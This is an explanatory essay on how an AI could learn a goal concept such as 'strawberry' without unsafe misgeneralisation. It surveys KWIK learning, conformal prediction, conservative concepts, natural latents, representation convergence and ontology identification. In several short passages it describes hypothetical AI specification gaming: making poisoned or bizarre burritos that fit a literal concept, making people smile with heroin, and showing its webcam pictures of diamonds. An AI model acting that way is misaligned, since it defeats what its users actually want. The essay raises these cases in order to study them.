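Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, propose a framework that makes no assumption about how the cases arise. The learner, called a KWIK learner after the paper's title, receives one input at a time and either gives an answer or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct label. It fails if it gives a single wrong answer, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Even an opponent may choose the inputs, so the guarantee still applies when the AI's own behaviour affects which objects it meets.

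The simplest KWIK algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when they all agree. Suppose that its list for the number game is:

- odd numbers
- odd numbers from 3 to 19
- primes from 3 to 19
- numbers that are divisible by neither 4 nor 7

All four hypotheses include 11, so the learner classifies 11 as in. They disagree about 9, which is odd but not prime, so the learner requests its label. If 9 is out, only the primes hypothesis remains, and the learner needs no more labels. Each request eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a list of |*H*| hypotheses requires at most |*H*| − 1 requests, three in this case.

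The guarantee fails if the true concept isn't on the list. Suppose the other player is thinking of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8. These do not include 17, but all four hypotheses do, so the learner confidently gives the wrong answer without asking. Similarly, if none of an AI's hypotheses about strawberries involves poison, they will all include a poisoned one. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar limit on classifiers that track their uncertainty with probabilities. Such a classifier can be unsure about an American tank in sunshine only if it has a variable for how much the light matters.

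Longer lists make this failure less likely but can require far more questions. With the 2^20 hypotheses of the PAC example, the simple algorithm could need 1,048,575 questions in the worst case. Mistakes in the labels make things harder too. Suppose User2 presses the button for a certain type of object only some of the time, and the AI wants to know how often. The method in Li and colleagues requires

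(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

labels, which comes to about 1,520 for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, and that covers just one type of object.

According to MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, one of the main problems with KWIK learning is that the actual universe won't be among the hypotheses, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Jessica Taylor, who gave the talk behind the article, was working on a weaker requirement. The AI's probabilities for the hypotheses may be wrong, as long as it gives each one at least 1/*k* of the probability an ideal reasoner would. She reported some promising initial results for simple settings but hadn't finished the work.

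### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of plausible labels for each case instead of a single label. It scores how strange the case would be under each possible label and compares that score with the scores of earlier labeled cases. Suppose there are 99 earlier cases and all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability. Then the new case, with its true label, has a 5% chance of being one of the five strangest. If the method drops every label that would put the new case among the five strangest, the remaining set will include the true label at least 95% of the time.

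A predictor that aims for 95% coverage needs more examples than the seven answers in the number game. With only seven, the new number has a 1 in 8 chance of being the strangest of the eight. That is more than the 5% of cases the predictor can miss, so it can never rule anything out, and its answer for every number is "in or out".

The more serious limitation is that coverage is only an average. If 4% of the objects are plastic strawberries, and the method gets all of them wrong but everything else right, its coverage is 96%, which satisfies the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues consider an average guarantee insufficient where a single error could do a lot of harm. An AI that makes its own objects will also tend to break the exchangeability assumption.

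### Conservative concepts and the burrito problem

The AI could stay close to the examples instead of working out exactly where the users' concept ends. Arbital calls a concept conservative if it is simple, fits the examples and includes as little else as possible. If the examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, "odd numbers" is simple but too broad, since it includes 9^999. A list of just those four numbers includes nothing else but isn't simple, so "primes from 3 to 19" is a reasonable compromise.

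The standard test is the burrito problem, in which an AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that people can safely eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably doesn't mention poison. The users could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but then the AI might use ricin, and if they added ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would avoid departing from the positive examples, so the users would only need to show it burritos that happen to be safe, without having to think of every danger.

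A reader suggested that this is just a classifier that penalizes false positives heavily, perhaps 100 times as much as false negatives. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, in which case the AI lacks the information to work out what the users meant. The penalty applies only to false positives in the training data. In the number game, "odd numbers" has none, so multiplying the penalty by 100 changes nothing.

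In one simple setting, conservatism guarantees that the AI accepts only real instances of a concept. The true concept must be a list of required attributes, all of which the AI can detect, and the labels must be correct. The conservative AI requires every attribute that all the positive examples share. Since every positive example meets the true requirements, the AI's list includes all of them, and anything it accepts must be a real instance. Five safe burritos would be enough to exclude botulinum, ricin and radioactive iodine, as long as the AI can check for the absence of each.

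This learner only makes mistakes by rejecting real instances, and with *n* yes-or-no attributes it makes at most *n* + 1 of them if someone corrects it each time. Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner, which is not allowed to make mistakes, can need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions for the same class of concepts. For 40 attributes, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner can need roughly a million questions. Wrongly rejecting a strawberry does very little harm in the pedestal task because the AI can pick up another one from the same box.

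If the AI requires every attribute its examples share, the concept it learns may be too narrow to be useful. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant attributes, such as whether the fruit leans left, and each varies independently with even odds. Five strawberries will agree on any one of these attributes 1/16 of the time, so the AI will wrongly require about 62 of them. A sixth strawberry then has about a 1 in 2^62 chance of qualifying. With 20 examples, the expected number of accidental requirements drops to about 0.002. But if all 20 come from the same farm, the AI will still require that farm, which causes errors once it sees strawberries grown elsewhere.

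Taylor and colleagues describe the same tension with an AI that has seen scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and has to make another. The simplest concept may allow extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest allows only the original 10,000, and the AI can't copy any of them exactly. A system that has to make objects indistinguishable from the originals may fail just because it lacks the right shade of paint. The paper suggests accepting whatever is unambiguously positive. For the KWIK learner, that would be the numbers included in all its surviving hypotheses. The paper leaves open whether "conservative concept" refers to a single well-defined idea.

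### Why random examples favour smaller concepts

Probability theory offers a less arbitrary way to balance simplicity against narrowness. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used a similar number game to study how people generalise. Their judgements seemed to be based on similarity when they had few examples, but followed sharper rules when they had more. He explained this by supposing that people treat the examples as random draws from the concept.

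If a concept *h* has |*h*| members, and someone draws each example from it at random, the probability of getting a particular series of *n* examples is

(1/|*h*|)^*n*

*The Number Game & the Size Principle* explains that the formula gives smaller concepts an advantage that grows exponentially with the number of examples. The table compares concepts for the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, using the numbers from 1 to 100.

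| Concept | Members | Likelihood relative to "odd numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1 |
| Primes | 25 | 16 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | about 950 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | about 2,600 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | about 24,400 |

The figure for "primes from 3 to 19" is (50/7)^4. A concept containing only the four examples scores even higher, so judging concepts by size alone would produce the overly narrow concept that the AI is supposed to avoid. A penalty for complexity prevents this, because picking 4 numbers out of 100 takes about 22 bits, while picking the two endpoints of a range takes about 12.

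The same penalty determines when the AI should add a range to "primes". Specifying the endpoints takes about 12.3 bits, and each example within the range adds 1.84 bits of support for including them. Four examples provide 7.3 bits, so the AI should keep plain "primes", but seven provide 12.9 bits, which is enough to justify adding the range. The learner becomes more conservative as examples accumulate within the range, which seems about right.

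All of this assumes that the positive examples are drawn at random from the concept. In Arbital's version of the game, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. Every concept that fits the answers then predicts them with certainty, so smaller concepts gain no advantage. User1's shopping is somewhere between these cases. If he goes looking for strawberries, the assumption is roughly true, although he samples only the strawberries in nearby shops. The assumption is false if he picks up objects at random and waits to see whether User2 presses the button.

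The size of a concept is also harder to define when its members aren't numbers. Suppose the AI compares "strawberries" with "strawberries that are safe to eat" after seeing five safe ones. If it counts the strawberries that exist and one in a million is poisonous, the narrower concept is favored by only about 1.000005 to 1. If it counts all the possible chemical compositions of a strawberry-shaped object, and 90% of those are poisonous, the narrower concept is favored by 100,000 to 1. If the AI can make objects, the second way of counting protects Sally much better, but the five strawberries give the AI no reason to choose it.

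### Can a conservative AI still go wrong?

A conservative concept limits what the AI may produce, but a powerful AI could still search within those limits for the strangest thing allowed. Arbital warns that anyone who relies on conservatism to prevent this has to be sure that the definition of "conservative" has no loopholes. One possible repair is to treat an object as exceptional if it is the only conservative instance with some other property the AI is looking for. But every object the AI plans to make is already special in that the AI plans to make it.

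Conservatism can also apply to plans. An AI asked to make a burrito follows a conservative plan if it buys ingredients and cooks them, but not if it builds the burrito with nanomachines. If the unusual plan has other advantages, the AI could flag the unusual step and let the users check it, though this helps less if they can't judge the step. Ordinary methods also aren't always good. In Arbital's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, the conservative AI sticks to drugs that already exist, such as heroin.

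Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way*, proposed doing without a special notion of conservatism. The AI would have a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and would make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which isn't the same as the most burrito-like thing. In the number game, 11 is a safer choice than 9 because it belongs to more of the plausible concepts, whether or not it is an especially good example of any of them. Christiano acknowledged that the proposal depends on having a good distribution.

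Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches are equivalent. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, an AI that maximises the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness and keep going until the result was unlike any burrito anyone has eaten. He acknowledged that this might not happen if one of the AI's hypotheses was that a burrito can be too fresh.

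The AI's choice depends on how much weight it gives that hypothesis. Suppose its main hypothesis gives the freshest burrito it has seen a 99% chance of qualifying and an absurdly fresh one 99.99%. A rival hypothesis also gives the first burrito 99%, but gives the absurdly fresh one no chance. If the rival has a weight of 5%, the absurdly fresh burrito's overall chance is about 95%, so the AI makes the less fresh one. If the rival's weight is below about 1%, the AI makes the absurdly fresh one. Christiano's proposal would therefore be conservative for an AI that gives cautious hypotheses enough weight, but Yudkowsky has a point that maximising probability doesn't ensure conservatism on its own.

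### Learning several concepts and asking which one was meant

When the examples are ambiguous, the AI could learn several rival concepts instead of choosing one. Stuart Armstrong calls his version of this idea concept extrapolation. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a set of training images in which smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". Either the face or the text would explain the labels. In later images, the two don't match. Armstrong's group published a benchmark in which the AI has to produce several candidates for what the labels meant when it detects such a mismatch.

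There are far more than two candidates. Armstrong's simpler example uses images with one handwritten digit above another, where both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of the top digit, or any other part of either digit. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled images to decide which features matter. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the left and right halves of the digits vary separately, the useful distinction is between left and right.

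*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) also uses unlabelled cases. Its method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs. All of them must fit the labelled examples, but their predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting must be as statistically independent as possible. A few more labels are then enough to choose between the outputs. In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures had water behind it and every landbird had land. If the method works as intended, one output should learn to classify by the bird and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a duck on grass will show which output to keep.

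For the pedestal, the unlabelled cases would have to include the kinds of object that the AI might later make, not just supermarket fruit. The AI might also ask about the wrong differences, such as lighting and leaf shape, for a week before it asked about poison.

Language models can use what they have learned about people to guess which difference matters. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2023) compared them with human participants on six classification tasks with ambiguous instructions or examples. Only models that were both large, with up to 175 billion parameters, and trained on human feedback approached or exceeded human accuracy. This is decent evidence that training on human text and judgements can supply some of the bias that the examples lack. However, a model that is good at guessing the likely meaning can still be poor at noticing when it doesn't know the meaning.

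### Noticing that an object is unfamiliar

An AI that can't list the rival concepts might still notice that an object is unlike anything in its training data and ask about it. The natural measure of unfamiliarity is how improbable the object is according to a model of that data. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this measure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

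Probability densities depend on how one measures things. Suppose the strawberries in the training data are between 2 and 4 cm wide, with every width in that range equally common. By width, no strawberry is more typical than another. But volume grows with the cube of the width, so when the same strawberries are measured by volume, the density at 2 cm is four times the density at 4 cm, and the largest strawberries look comparatively unusual. As with "grue", which examples look typical depends on the vocabulary the designers start with.

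Some limits also remain whatever measure is chosen. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues prove several impossibility results, including that no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar cases if they may overlap with familiar ones. Good plastic strawberries, for example, overlap with real ones for a detector that uses only images. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is possible, which restrict the kinds of unfamiliar case that can occur.

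Even with a perfect detector, the AI would still have to decide which differences are worth asking about. If a strawberry has 1,000 independent attributes, and each falls outside the range of the training examples 0.1% of the time, about 63% of ordinary strawberries will be unfamiliar in at least one respect. Asking about all of them would exhaust User2, so the AI needs some idea of which attributes she cares about, which is part of what it was trying to learn.

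Training can also discourage a system from asking. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t*, then awarding one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This scoring would give an AI a reason to ask about the number 9, but only if it had noticed that its four examples were all prime.

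## Whether machines and people sort the world into the same kinds

Small children learn a new word from a few examples, and they rarely conclude that "strawberry" means "red thing held up by an adult". In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) infer that a child must do nearly all the work of picking out things a word could refer to before hearing the word. A capable AI that did the same would form the concept "strawberry" from observing the world, because strawberries really do form a group. The users' labels would only have to supply the name.

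The hope that an AI shares its users' concepts combines three claims: that the AI has a concept close to their concept of a strawberry, that the two concepts are identical, and that the users can find the AI's version among everything else it has learned. Evidence that the concepts are close doesn't show that they are identical or that anyone can find the AI's version.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

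A strawberry contains roughly 5 × 10²³ molecules, but a few facts about it, such as its variety, size and ripeness, are enough to predict how it will taste to Sally or how long it will keep in the fridge. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that most of the physical world is like this. He claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the information about a system that matters far away from it, in space or in some other sense, is much smaller than a full description of the system. He also claims that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. His version in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* covers only most human concepts.

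People have nearly identical brains but still divide the world differently. Some languages use one word for both green and blue, and some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. An AI might likewise use a concept that is as natural as zero but that no human has thought of yet.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that people's interests affect which natural concepts they learn, but not which ones exist. Someone who doesn't care about fruit may never form the concept of a strawberry, but if she does, there may be no other natural concept that is almost the same. This matters for the pedestal, because rough guidance would be enough if the available concepts were very different from each other. The reply seems more convincing for "strawberry" than for "strawberry that is safe to eat", since safety depends on the dose of a poison and on who is eating.

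*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, distinguishes the hypothesis that many minds learn similar concepts from a particular mathematical account of what those concepts are. That account could be wrong even if the hypothesis is right.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's version of the mathematics starts with several observable parts of the world, *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ, and a latent variable Λ that explains them. For a piece of fruit, the parts could be its colour, its seeds, its smell and its taste, and Λ could be its species. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

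- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent of one another, so *P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part on its own determines Λ, so Λ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) for every *i*.

In the example, mediation means that someone who already knows the fruit is a strawberry learns nothing more about its taste from its smell. Redundancy means that someone could identify the strawberry by smell in the dark, or by taste with a blocked nose.

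Real strawberries satisfy neither condition exactly. Redder ones tend to be sweeter, so colour and taste are related even among strawberries. Including ripeness in Λ would improve mediation but weaken redundancy, because the seeds reveal little about how ripe the fruit is.

Wentworth and Lorell allow approximate versions of both conditions, and they get better results by grouping the parts. In their example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, one roll gives little information about the bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, we may be able to infer both the species and the ripeness of a strawberry from its colour and smell together, and also from its seeds and taste together. The latent then has to be recoverable from each large group of clues, not from every single clue.

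Suppose a crate holds equal numbers of strawberries and raspberries, and each clue independently identifies the fruit correctly 95% of the time. Before examining a fruit, a person has 1 bit of uncertainty about its species. One clue reduces this to 0.29 bits on average, two clues to 0.12, and five to about 0.007.

The main theorem concerns two agents, such as User2 and the AI. It assumes that their probabilistic models make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each agent's latent accounts for every statistical connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. User2 can then guarantee that her latent is a function of the AI's, whichever latent the AI uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

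The "if" part holds because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine User2's latent, so it is information they share. The AI's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI could use a complete record of *X*₁ as its latent. That would meet the theorem's assumptions, because once *X*₁ is known, observing it again adds no information about *X*₂. The AI could also use *X*₂. So User2 has her guarantee only if her latent can be recovered from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone.

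If the AI's latent is also natural, the two latents contain the same information and differ only in how they encode it. The result also tolerates small errors. If the AI's latent accounts perfectly for the connections between two groups of clues, the uncertainty it leaves about User2's latent is at most twice the redundancy error. With five clues from the crate in each group, this bound is about 0.014 bits. With one clue in each, it is 0.57 bits out of the original 1, which is too weak to guarantee much.

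The theorem is an advance on the general hope, but its assumptions matter a great deal for the pedestal. Agreement about predictions always depends on a particular environment. For example, if real strawberries, perfect visual imitations and other objects are equally common, appearance leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about whether an object is a strawberry. "Strawberry" may have been a natural latent between appearance and taste in the supermarket, but it isn't one in that mixture. An AI that makes convincing imitations could change the environment in this way.

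User2's concept may also not be natural. If she means "strawberry that Sally can eat", and Sally has an allergy, no part of the fruit shows whether it qualifies. Even when the theorem applies, the AI's latent may include much more than the species, such as the farm, the weather and the shape of the leaves. User2's concept is then a function of the AI's latent, but may not be a separate item in the AI's model.

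Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument, separate from the theorem, for expecting minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connections between the parts, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it.

### Do networks trained on different data become alike?

Some evidence for convergence comes from ordinary neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

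A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using photographs and captions from Wikipedia. For each photograph, they found the ten other photographs closest to it in the vision model, then the ten captions closest to its own caption in the language model. The score is the fraction the two sets share. For example, if a strawberry photograph and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.2.

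Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues suggest that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks favour simple solutions.

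They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. A certain type of learner makes the similarity between them equal, apart from a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If strawberries and cream occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, the similarity between them is log 10. Suppose that every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that different events never share either. Photographs then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a learner that sees only photographs learns the same similarities as one that reads only sentences.

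Real photographs and sentences don't correspond exactly. "Strawberries in a bowl" describes thousands of photographs, and a sentence can mention a smell, which no photograph records. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

Later researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such scores. In a collection of about a thousand photographs, a raspberry may be the closest thing to a strawberry only because the collection has nothing closer, so very different models will both match the two. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or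 between two language models, remained much larger.

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The models seem to form similar broad groups, such as pictures that show fruit, but to differ in which strawberries they place closest together. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the gains levelled off at around 100 to 250 words.

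In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) were concerned that large models can score well by chance. They shuffled the pairs to find the score unrelated representations would get, then rescaled the results so that chance counted as zero. After this correction, the correlation between one measure of overall structure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near one another but not on the distances between them.

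Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction can itself remove the trend in overall structure because of how it handles the best match among many layers, so they consider the question about overall structure open.

Findings also differ on whether better language models still become more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning tests and found that the trend levelled off among recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again in 21 language models when the captions were clean and detailed. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its overlap with vision models was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people,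 but only 0.26 for short machine-written ones. The overlap itself rose above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

Some of the resemblance may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing about strawberries, so their similarity must come from their shared design and their inputs. Most of the tests also use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, which an AI needs in order to put something on a pedestal.

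*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If real strawberries and good imitations both produce a certain state in a network, the state might represent "strawberry" or "strawberry or good imitation". Finding a matching state in a second network wouldn't show which of the two it represents.

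### Asking people and machines for the odd one out

Networks could agree with one another and still differ from people. Researchers usually check this with THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three of the images and choose the one least like the other two. Given a strawberry, a lime and a fire engine, most people would presumably choose the fire engine, but someone thinking about colour might choose the lime. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), the dataset contains 4.70 million such judgements from 12,340 people. Researchers can run the same test on a network by finding the two images with the most similar representations and counting the third as the network's choice.

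People often disagree about the answer, which limits how well any model can score. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. The study found that a network's size and design had little effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Food, which includes strawberries, was among the categories that networks represented well.

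In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied why people and networks make the odd-one-out choices they do. They simulated 20 million such choices by VGG-16, an image classifier, using 24,102 images of the same kinds of object that people had judged. They then looked for a small set of properties that would predict the choices, and found 70 for the network and 68 for people.

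Two raters sorted the properties into visual ones, such as "round" or "green", semantic ones, such as "food-related", and mixtures of the two. People's choices depended mainly on semantic properties, while the network relied much more on visual ones and mixtures. The raters found a similar difference in four other networks. Direct comparison showed that some of the network's properties only approximated the human ones they had at first appeared to match. For example, the network might group a strawberry with a lime partly because both are round, while a person would group them because both are fruit.

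Language models have roughly the opposite weakness. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models matched people well on properties that don't involve the senses or movement but less well on those that do. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, came closer than GPT-3.5. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts learned from text alone could predict human judgements and corresponded closely to patterns of brain activity. A model can evidently learn a lot about strawberries by reading, though one would expect gaps in what it learns about their smell and taste.

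Researchers have also tried to make vision models judge similarity more as people do. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* describes adjusting a network's representations to fit the THINGS answers. Fitting them as closely as possible can make the network less useful for other tasks, so the researchers developed a method that changes the broad arrangement of images while preserving each image's close neighbours. For example, it would move images of strawberries closer to images of other fruit without changing which strawberry images are closest to each other.

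*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a larger project published in Nature in 2025, used a model adjusted to human judgements to generate training data for other vision models. The researchers tested the resulting models on broad categories, fine distinctions and the boundaries between categories. Every model improved, with the largest gains on broad categories. In one of the three tests, the models scored above the human reliability score of 89.21%.

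The correct answer was whatever most participants chose, so that result doesn't mean the models understood the objects better than people did. If 90% of people give one answer and the rest divide evenly between the other two, a pair of people will agree only about 81.5% of the time, while a model that always gives the popular answer will score 100%.

Similarity judgements also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) used an odd-one-out test with an extra image for context, and models that used this context matched people's choices better. A single fixed arrangement of objects can't capture the effect of context, even if it closely fits people's average answers.

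THINGS has a more basic limitation for the pedestal task because it consists of photographs. People would give the same answers for a photograph of a good plastic strawberry as for one of a real strawberry, so a model could match human similarity judgements perfectly without distinguishing real strawberries from plastic ones.

### Patterns that people don't use

Networks can also classify objects correctly using information that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that an existing network would put it in a different category, then labeled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to any person might now be labeled "cat".

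A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the researchers had chosen the false categories at random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the researchers gave every picture the label of the category after its own, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly. The faint patterns the researchers had added must therefore carry real information about the categories.

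Ilyas and colleagues call such faint patterns non-robust features because they are useful but not robust. Let *y* be +1 for a strawberry and −1 for anything else, and let *f*(*x*) be how strongly the feature appears in image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to every image.

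Some neural networks have found regularities in their data that people don't use, which counts against any simple version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. An AI whose concept of "strawberry" relied on such regularities might put a faintly patterned tomato on the pedestal.

Supporters of natural latents can reasonably reply that a pattern of pixels fails the redundancy condition because it can't be recovered from a fruit's smell or taste. The networks in the experiment had only pictures and labels. A system that also learned from touch, smell and the results of its own actions would probably depend less on such patterns, but the reply doesn't show that it would stop using them altogether.

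Some image classifiers rely more on texture than shape, while people do the opposite. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. A network like that might well classify a banana with the skin of a strawberry as a strawberry.

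The bias came largely from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. Even without this retraining, some later models choose the shape almost as often as people do. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that a very large vision model chose it 87% of the time.

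Progress on non-robust features has been slower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised the best accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures to 74% and estimated that people would get about 90% right. Most of the pictures people would get wrong had been altered so much that the original label no longer fitted.

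A preference for shape makes a model classify more like a person, but a plastic strawberry has the same shape as a real one. A network that relied on very fine texture might be better at detecting the plastic, so copying how people perceive things doesn't always bring an AI closer to what they care about.

### A close concept, the same concept, or one the users can find

There is good evidence that capable models have a concept close to "strawberry". Models trained in very different ways agree about broad categories, and their groupings partly match people's. Food is one of the categories that match better. A close concept may be enough for an AI that takes a strawberry from a supermarket shelf.

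None of this shows that an AI's concept is exactly the same as ours. Vision and language models organise fine distinctions differently, and the networks Mahner and colleagues studied gave more weight to appearance than people did. It isn't clear what an exact match would be, since User1 and User2 may disagree about a borderline fruit. The theorem about natural latents describes conditions for an exact match, but nobody has shown that "strawberry", as people use the word, meets them in every environment an AI could create.

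A similarity score compares two whole arrangements of images or captions, so it doesn't identify which part of a network represents strawberries. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, captured most of the agreement between language and vision. That narrows the search but doesn't single out one concept. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a simple learned map from a vision model to a language model was enough for good captions and answers about pictures, so everyday concepts may be fairly easy to translate. But researchers fit such a map to examples, and if those include no plastic strawberries, the map could link the vision model's concept to either "strawberry" or "looks like a strawberry".

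## Finding the strawberry inside a learned model

Even if the AI's world model contains strawberries, perhaps because "strawberry" is a natural latent, the designers must still find the part of the model that represents them before they can make the goal concept *G* refer to it. The model may consist of billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers call this task ontology identification. An ontology is the set of basic things a model works with, such as fruits, cells or atoms, and the AI's may differ from the designers' or change as it learns.

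### Counting carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond instead of a strawberry, because diamond seems easy to define. The amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The problem is how to program a hypothetical AI with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Because the definition is precise and computing power is unlimited, any remaining difficulty must come from connecting the definition to the AI's model.

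The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the problem of the unknown substrate. A carbon atom has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. Even programmers who knew all of physics might not know how the AI's model stores a carbon atom, which is the problem of the unknown representation.

AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, shows how bad the second problem can be. It considers every program up to a certain length and running time, and gives the most weight to those that best predict its sensory input. The best program presumably contains some description of the world. But the programmers understand only its output, a prediction of what the webcam will show, and they have no general rule for counting the diamonds represented in an arbitrary program. If they asked the agent to see pictures of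 diamonds instead, it would put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

One remedy is to fix the format of the model in advance. Suppose every model the AI can consider is a list of atoms, and each entry gives the atom's type and the atoms it is bound to. If carbon is type 6, a short program can count the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic and supposes that its programmers know only the physics of about 1900, so the atoms in its models have no nuclei.

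Real atoms have nuclei, which AIXI-atomic can't represent. It still sees the results of nuclear and quantum physics experiments, and has to explain them using its simple atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, built from simple atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside this imagined computer. It wouldn't count a diamond in a jeweller's window, because it would take that diamond to be part of the simulation.

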